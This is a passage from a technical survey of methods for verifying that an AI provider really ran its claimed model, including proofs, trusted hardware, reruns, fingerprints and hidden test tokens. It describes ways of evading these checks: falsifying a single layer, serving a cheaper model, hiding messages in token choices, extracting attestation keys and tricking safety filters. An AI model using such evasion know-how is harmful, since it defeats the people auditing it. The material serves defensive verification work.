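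The projections are uncertain because they assume a GPU would be 15 to 30 times faster than the CPU. The attention circuit for GPT-2 has four times as many rows as the one that took 184 seconds, so the CPU would probably need about 740 seconds. Wang's projection of 25 seconds for this part matches a speedup of 30, while a speedup of 15 would give about 49 seconds.

*Seal, Then Sample* gives measurements for complete models, though its proofs are not zero-knowledge. The system divides a model into chunks, roughly two per layer. It always proves the first and last chunks, which connect the proof to the prompt and the reply, plus a random sample of the rest. The total proving times for TinyLlama on a CPU server were as follows.

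| Random chunks proved | Time | Chance of finding a single false chunk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 45 | 62.5 s | 0% |
| 2 of 45 | 159.1 s | 4.4% |
| 5 of 45 | 276.8 s | 11.1% |
| 10 of 45 | 324.7 s | 22.2% |
| All 45 | 1,256.1 s | 100% |

Proving five random chunks of a reply takes 22% as long as proving all of it, but catches a single false chunk only 11% of the time. With the same average proving time, the provider could fully prove 22% of its replies, which would catch a false reply 22% of the time. Proving part of every reply is better only when a false reply contains many false chunks. If every chunk were false, requiring a proof of just one would expose the provider.

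The number of false chunks depends on the reason for cheating. A provider that wants to save money has to skip work, which makes many chunks false. An attacker who only wants to change the reply can do all the work and falsify one step. The attacker computes the first layers honestly, replaces their output with values that lead to the desired reply, and computes the remaining layers honestly from those values.

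Checking some layers doesn't give the soundness of checking all of them. Sable's verifier can rely on 153 random positions because the encoding spreads any change across many positions. A model's layers have no such redundancy, so a single false step can be confined to one layer, and a proof that skips that layer can't reveal it.

The same system has run on models from GPT-2 to Llama-2-70B. On a laptop, it proved five of GPT-2's 27 chunks in 28 seconds. On a CPU server, it proved five of Llama-2-70B's 163 chunks in 21 minutes. Only three of those five were chosen at random, so a single false chunk would go undetected about 98% of the time. Running the integer model beforehand on a text of at most eight tokens took 13.5 hours. The test shows that the method can handle a model of this size, but it doesn't show that a service could use it.

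A low chance of detection can still deter a provider if the penalty is high enough. With a 3 in 161 chance of detection, the penalty must be more than 54 times what the provider gains by cheating, or 537 times if the auditor checks only one request in ten. Such fines may deter a company that wants to save on computing, but they are less likely to stop someone who needs only one false reply to steal a large sum.

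When only some layers can be checked, Wang suggests choosing those where errors would affect the output most. In GPT-2, the half of the layers chosen this way accounts for 64.7% of the model's measured sensitivity to errors, compared with 54.3% for a random half. But the provider can use its own weights to work out which layers will be chosen and cheat in the others. Wang therefore presents the method as a way to save effort and says that full soundness requires checking every layer.

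Song samples small pieces of the computation, with the more expensive pieces more likely to come up. By default, the proof is meant to catch any reply for which at least half of the computation is false. Each sample then has at least an even chance of hitting a false piece, so 105 samples all miss with a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even if the provider can try 2⁶⁴ times, its chance of success is at most

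$$2^{64} \times 2^{-105} = 2^{-41}.$$

The design uses three such groups of samples, or 315 in all, but a provider could still falsify just under half of the computation in every reply and always pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would take 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving. Song defends the default by arguing that the common ways of saving money, such as switching to a smaller model, make nearly all of the computation false.

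### Proving only a small filter

A provider can show that a safety filter approved a reply by proving only the filter's run on the finished reply, without proving the main model's run.

An early study of proofs of inference, *The Cost of Intelligence* (Cao, Cosby and colleagues, 2023), compared the proving time and memory use of six proof systems on simple networks of increasing size. The researchers, from the start-up Modulus Labs, also examined what performance practical uses would need and proposed building a custom prover.

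Current times vary widely with the size of the model and the prover:

| What the proof covers | Input | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| Test network, 0.5 million parameters | 128 tokens | 1.6 s on a laptop |
| Test network, 8.4 million parameters | 128 tokens | 6.0 s on a laptop |
| Test network, 134 million parameters | 128 tokens | 25 s on a laptop |
| Gemma 3 270M, with DeepProve | 64 tokens | 270 s |
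| Gemma 3 270M, with DeepProve | 1,024 tokens | 1,278 s |
| Main operations of models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 512 tokens | 41–59 s |

The three test networks come from *Seal, Then Sample*. They are untrained blocks without attention, and the proofs are not zero-knowledge, so a real filter of the same size would probably take longer to prove. Xia and colleagues measured the DeepProve times. The last row comes from *zkLLMPoT*, which timed the operations separately. A filter with a few million parameters might take several seconds to prove, while one based on a small language model takes from under a minute to more than twenty minutes.

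Faster GPU provers could shorten these times, but probably not to milliseconds. Sable's many small sumcheck rounds take about 46 to 68 milliseconds per layer, however small the layer is. If a filter with 24 layers needed as many rounds per layer, those rounds alone would take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds.

Even a 1.6-second proof is far too slow to approve each token of a reply that arrives at 50 tokens per second, but it could keep up with blocks of 100 tokens, which take two seconds to write. The filter would then have to check each block without the rest of the reply, and might miss instructions that look harmless until the last step.

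Some rules can be checked without a neural network, such as whether a payment is below a spending limit, which only requires comparing two numbers. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) reports proofs of simple rules that took less than 10 milliseconds to make on one virtual CPU core and were 608 bytes long. Such a proof would fit easily into an agent's workflow, but it can't show whether a paragraph of text is dangerous.

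The client doesn't need a proof of the filter either if the filter is public and reads only the visible reply, because the client can run it directly. A proof is useful when the filter's weights are secret, when the filter also reads hidden text such as the model's private reasoning, or when the client's device is too weak to run it.

A proof that the filter ran also doesn't show that the filter was right. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use trusted hardware to show that a filter ran, and warn that a malicious developer could trick the filter into approving harmful output. A zero-knowledge proof of the filter would have the same weakness, and the provider could also replace the main model as long as the filter approved the replies.

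### Choosing a proof for each kind of check

None of these methods is fast enough to check every token before release. They differ in how well they protect a reply or action that can be delayed, and in what an auditor can learn from them afterward.

| Method | Before a reply or action takes effect | In a later audit |
|---|---|---|
| Full proof of every reply | Works if the action can wait for minutes | Covers every reply |
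| Full proofs of random replies | Leaves most replies unchecked | Finds frequent cheating |
| Proofs of random layers | Will probably miss a single false step | Finds cheating that skips much of the work or happens often |
| Proof of a small filter | Could work within seconds if the filter is very small | Shows that the filter ran, but not which model wrote the reply |

A provider can combine these approaches. Suppose an agent service makes a payment after one reply in 1,000. It could fully prove all of those replies, plus another one in 1,000 chosen at random. At an overhead of 72 times, this would add about 14% to its GPU cost. Each payment would wait about four minutes for FlashProve to prove a full batch, plus any time in the queue. The provider should not decide which replies need a proof, since it could label a payment as routine. The bank could instead refuse any payment that arrives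 without a valid proof.

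## Faster checks that do not use a full proof

A provider that can't keep clients waiting minutes for a proof can give them some evidence almost at once, but the faster methods guarantee less than a proof does. With most of them, the client has to trust a chip maker or another party that holds the weights, or accept that some cheating will go unnoticed.

### Trusted hardware

A GPU with confidential computing, paired with a suitable CPU, runs software in a sealed environment. The machine's operator can start or stop the software but shouldn't be able to read or change anything inside.

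The client uses attestation to check what is running inside the sealed environment. As the machine starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads and signs the result. The GPU signs with a private key that NVIDIA builds into it at the factory. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that a verification service compares the signed reports from the GPU and the CPU with known good values. The sealed environment receives secrets, such as the key to the encrypted weights, only if the values match.

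Attestation covers the software, so the software has to check the weights. *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026), an online survey, describes how the company Tinfoil does this. Tinfoil publishes a hash of the weight files, and the machine refuses to read any part of a file that doesn't match. The client needs the signed report and the published hash, but not the weights.

The client normally checks the attestation once, before its first request, so the check adds no time per token. The remaining slowdown comes from protecting the data and commands that pass between the chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a throughput loss of about 1% to 3% on well-configured B200 GPUs, but 30% to 40% with standard software. On the newer B300, NVIDIA reports losses of 1.0% to 7.5%, while *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang,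 2026) measured 13% to 27%. All these figures come from companies that sell confidential computing and would benefit from reporting low losses, so the high figures are more credible.

The losses vary so much because they depend on how the software uses the GPU. The computation itself hardly slows down, and Yin and Wang found that matrix products ran at 99.8% of their normal speed. But submitting work to the GPU takes much longer than usual. In Asad and Grunseid's test, submitting one task took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.5. A program that imitated one decode step by submitting about 181 tasks took 6.4 milliseconds instead of 2.6. When it bundled all the tasks into one submission, it took 2.59 milliseconds instead of 2.50.

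The 3% slowdown from trusted hardware adds about 0.6 milliseconds per token for a user who receives a token every 19 milliseconds. If the same percentage held for a robot's model that takes 100 milliseconds to run, it would add 3 milliseconds. Trusted hardware is therefore fast enough for chat, speech and many robots.

Its main weakness is physical access. NVIDIA's design is meant to stop software attacks and basic physical ones, such as reading the traffic between the CPU and the GPU, but not "sophisticated physical attacks" or denial of service (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*).

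In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue demonstrated an excluded attack, TEE.fail, by placing a device between a server's CPU and its memory. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker can use TEE.fail to extract the keys that sign attestations, and then run AI workloads without the protections clients expect. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says such physical attacks remain out of scope.

That exclusion matters more for checking a provider than for most other uses, because a provider that owns its servers has physical access to them and is also the party the client wants to check. Attestation is better evidence when the provider rents its servers from a cloud company that has no reason to help it cheat.

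Outsiders also have trouble examining the hardware. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes NVIDIA's system as proprietary and highly complex. Yin and Wang found that on B300 servers with several linked GPUs, a customer's attestation doesn't yet cover the software that controls the links.

### Running the model again

A checker that has the weights can run the model again on the prompt and reply. As in prefill, it can process all the tokens in parallel, so this takes much less time than writing the reply. Sable's engine takes about 150 seconds to write 4,000 tokens for one user but less than two seconds to read the same number, so a recheck would be at least 75 times faster.

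The gain is smaller on servers that generate text for many users at once. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) say in *DiFR* that prefill often has three to five times the throughput of decode.

A checker could even approve text before the user sees it. At 50 tokens per second, a model takes two seconds to write a block of 100 tokens. A checker that had already processed the earlier conversation could check that block in well under a second at the reading speed of Sable's engine. But the checker needs the model's weights and suitable GPUs. A company that keeps its weights secret could give them only to an auditor it trusts, and the client would have to trust that auditor too.

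The simplest test is whether the second run gives exactly the same result. Ordinary servers often fail it because floating-point results depend on how the software groups its additions. Software that always groups them the same way can be slower. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) puts the throughput loss of Thinking Machines' 2025 version at about 20%.

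On a shared server, the loss can be much larger. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test with 11 simultaneous requests, only one of which needed a reproducible reply. Throughput fell by 56% because all 11 had to use the slower software.

Other results from 2026 show smaller slowdowns. *EigenAI* (2026) reports only about 1.8% more latency, and Cankaya notes that DeepSeek-V4's developers claim minimal overhead. *CoRun* (2026) describes a server that keeps the fast standard software and controls the shape of each batch, partly by padding it. This server's throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of software designed to give a request the same result whatever batch it is in.

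Exact rechecking may fail even on servers that have a reproducible mode. *Vosti* (2026) reports tests of these modes in vLLM and SGLang that varied the batch size, how the server splits long prompts, its reuse of earlier text, and whether it used prefill or decode. Both programs still produced mismatched scores. A difference between prefill and decode would be a particular problem, because a fast recheck processes in one pass the tokens that the model generated one at a time. The checker would then have to repeat the slow token-by-token process or tolerate small differences.

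Special software may not be necessary. Cankaya ran unmodified inference programs repeatedly and got bit-for-bit identical results as long as the GPU type, software versions, number format, division of work among GPUs and batch size stayed the same. Only the batch size normally changes while a service is running, so the provider has to record just one extra whole number each time the model runs. The checker doesn't need to see the other requests in the batch, because their contents never affected the result. Under these conditions, results varied only for some integer-format models whose software adds certain numbers in whatever order they arrive.

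Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four types of NVIDIA GPU on an ordinary CPU, so a checker doesn't need the same hardware as the provider. Most tests covered individual parts of a model with 4 billion parameters, but one covered a complete pass.

### Refereed disputes

When two parties run the same model and get different results, a referee can decide who is right without running the whole model. Suppose the model has 64 layers. The referee first asks both parties for a hash of the values after layer 32. If the hashes match, the first disagreement is in the second half of the model, and otherwise it is in the first half. Six such questions narrow the dispute to one layer, and a similar search within that layer narrows it to one operation. The referee runs that operation and penalizes whoever got it wrong.

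The method needs only one honest party, but that party has to run the model for the reply being checked. A client can arrange this by sending the same job to several providers, as in Verde, a system that dcolley describes. Alternatively, the provider can publish its result and let anyone challenge it within a set period. The user can read the reply immediately, but it isn't final until that period ends. In systems that record results on a blockchain, the period is typically seven days, according to *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025).

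A false reply becomes final if no honest party reruns the computation. Challengers need the prompt and the weights, so the method is a poor fit for secret models and private conversations. The computation must also be exactly reproducible, or honest parties would dispute rounding differences.

### Fingerprints and statistical checks

A checker can also accept results that are close to its own, even if they aren't identical. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider save a fingerprint of the largest activations in the model's last layer. Rounding affects large values less than small ones, so honest runs on different GPUs should nearly agree on the largest activations. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with 262,000 bytes for all the activations. A 500-token reply needs about 4 KB. The checker runs the model over the finished reply, up to 100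 times faster than the model wrote it, and compares its own largest activations with the fingerprint.

In tests on three models, TOPLOC caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. But Karvonen and colleagues later reported that its single threshold for all models misses small changes such as lower-precision weights. TOPLOC's detection rate was 82.59% in a comparison in *TensorCommitments* (2026).

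Karvonen and colleagues also point out that no such fingerprint can show whether the model wrote the text. A provider could write any text it likes, run the real model over it and send a valid fingerprint, because the fingerprint only shows what the model computes when it reads the text.

Their own method, Token-DiFR, checks how the provider chose each token. Most serving software adds random noise to the tokens' scores and picks the token with the highest total. If the provider and the checker use the same random seed, the checker can recompute the totals *z* and measure how far the provider's token falls short of the best one:

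$$\delta = z_{\text{best}} - z_{\text{provider}}.$$

Suppose the checker's totals are 7.31 for "Queens" and 7.30 for "New", and the provider sent "New". Rounding could easily explain a difference of 0.01, but a difference of 3 would be suspicious. With honest inference, more than 98% of the tokens match exactly. The provider only has to send the reply.

Most tokens also match when a provider cheats by using lower precision, so the checker has to average over many of them. Token-DiFR needed about 300 tokens to distinguish a 4-bit model from the 16-bit original almost perfectly, with a false alarm rate of at most 1%. When only the model's stored keys and values were reduced to 8 bits, detection took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Activation-DiFR compares compressed activations, called fingerprints, and needed two tokens to detect the 4-bit model. But the provider has to send the fingerprints, and the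 method has the same gap as TOPLOC.

A 1% false alarm rate is too high to penalize a provider after a single test. An auditor testing 10,000 honest samples would flag about 100 of them, so the auditor should test again with more tokens before accusing a provider. Differences in hardware make small changes by the provider harder to detect. When honest runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B came from both A100 and H200 GPUs, the standard version of Token-DiFR couldn't reliably detect when a provider had made the model's choices slightly more random than promised.

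*TensorCommitments* presents a method that lets the checker work without a GPU. The provider needs 98.6 milliseconds after the reply to prepare the evidence, and the checker needs 12 milliseconds to verify it. The corresponding times for zkLLM are 803 seconds and about 4 seconds. The new method's detection rate was 96.02%, so about one attempt in 25 went unnoticed. *TensorCommitments* says that the method doesn't prove the whole inference correct.

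A provider could also serve its users a cheaper model and run the real one only to answer checks. To prevent this, *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) has the provider commit to a fingerprint of every position before the checker asks about any of them. In tests on models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, every cheating strategy either failed the check or took almost as long as honest inference. An untested strategy could still succeed.

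These error rates apply only to the kinds of cheating the researchers tested. Someone who changes a single word, or hides a message by choosing among tokens with nearly equal scores, leaves far fewer traces than a provider that cuts costs. Cankaya therefore argues that statistical checks can limit hidden messages but can't rule them out the way an exact recheck could.

### Hiding test tokens in the prompt

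Some services hide the prompt from the provider. In secure multi-party computation, for example, several servers each hold a random-looking share of the prompt and compute the reply together, though none of them can read the prompt. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a service can also check the computation with little added overhead.

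The user adds three test tokens at random positions in the prompt and blocks all attention between them and the real tokens, so they can't affect the reply. A trusted party has already computed the correct scores for many sets of test tokens, and the user checks the provider's scores against them. The provider can't tell which tokens are tests. With 100 real tokens in the prompt, the three test tokens can occupy 176,851 different sets of positions.

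In the experiments, honest runs were easy to tell from dishonest ones. The differences in scores between honest runs added up to at most 11, while even a single step of fine-tuning produced a total difference of at least 471.

A provider could still leave out one random token of this prompt and pass 97% of the time. The second version therefore adds secret noise to all the real tokens, and a small program is trained to recognize that noise in the output. A provider that skips a token has at most a 1% chance of guessing the right noise. But the program recognizes the noise at each token only about 99% of the time. If its errors were independent, an honest run over 100 tokens would fail the check 63% of the time. Allowing a few errors would fix this but make it easier to skip tokens.

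The overhead is small only compared with private inference, which is itself slow. With two servers and Llama-2-7B, this method took 22 seconds for one token and about 38 minutes for 100. Pal and colleagues compare this with almost ten hours for zkLLM, but their zkLLM times rise roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, which suggests that they counted a separate proof for each token. A single proof of the finished reply would have been much faster.

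The user also has to trust that the servers don't all collude, and the method assumes public weights. The method may be more useful with trusted hardware, which also hides the prompt and slows inference only slightly. If an attacker forged the attestation but couldn't read the protected memory, the test tokens could still expose a substituted model.

### Combining hardware, challenges and proofs

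Chan and colleagues' Optimistic TEE-Rollups combine three of these checks. TEE stands for trusted execution environment, another name for the sealed environment. The hardware signs a statement that links hashes of the prompt and the reply to the attested software, and the client can accept the reply once it has checked the signature. For a set period afterward, anyone can rerun the model and start a refereed dispute. The system also picks about 1% of the work at random, and the provider must make a zero-knowledge proof for it. A provider that loses a dispute or fails a proof forfeits a deposit.

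The later checks help if someone steals the hardware's signing keys, because a false reply with a forged signature can still be challenged. But a client that acts on the reply immediately relies on the hardware alone.

The performance figures come from a simulation that assumed trusted hardware slows inference by 15% to 20%. With a 1% chance of a proof, the average latency was 0.8 seconds, compared with more than 1,200 seconds for a full proof of a model with 7 billion parameters. The 0.8 seconds is probably the wait for a reply with the hardware's signature. It can't include the wait for 1,200-second proofs, since a 1% chance of one would add 12 seconds to the average.

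| Method | Speed | What the client has to trust or accept | Does the checker need the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware | Throughput falls by about 1% to 8% on well-configured servers | The chip makers and the attested software, and that nobody has physically attacked the server | No |
| Exact rerun | Takes a fraction of the time needed to write the reply, if prefill gives identical results | The checker, unless the client reruns the model itself | Yes |
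| Refereed dispute | The reply arrives at once but may not be final for days | At least one honest party reruns the reply | Challengers do, but the referee needs only the data for one operation |
| TOPLOC and DiFR | Takes a fraction of the time needed to write the reply | The checker, some false alarms, and that small changes may go unnoticed | Yes |
| Hidden test tokens with multi-party computation | About 22 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters | The servers don't all cooperate to cheat, and the stored scores are correct | Only the input and output layers |
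| Optimistic TEE-Rollups | Under a second in simulation, but final only after the challenge period | The hardware at first, and later at least one honest challenger | The client doesn't, but challengers do |
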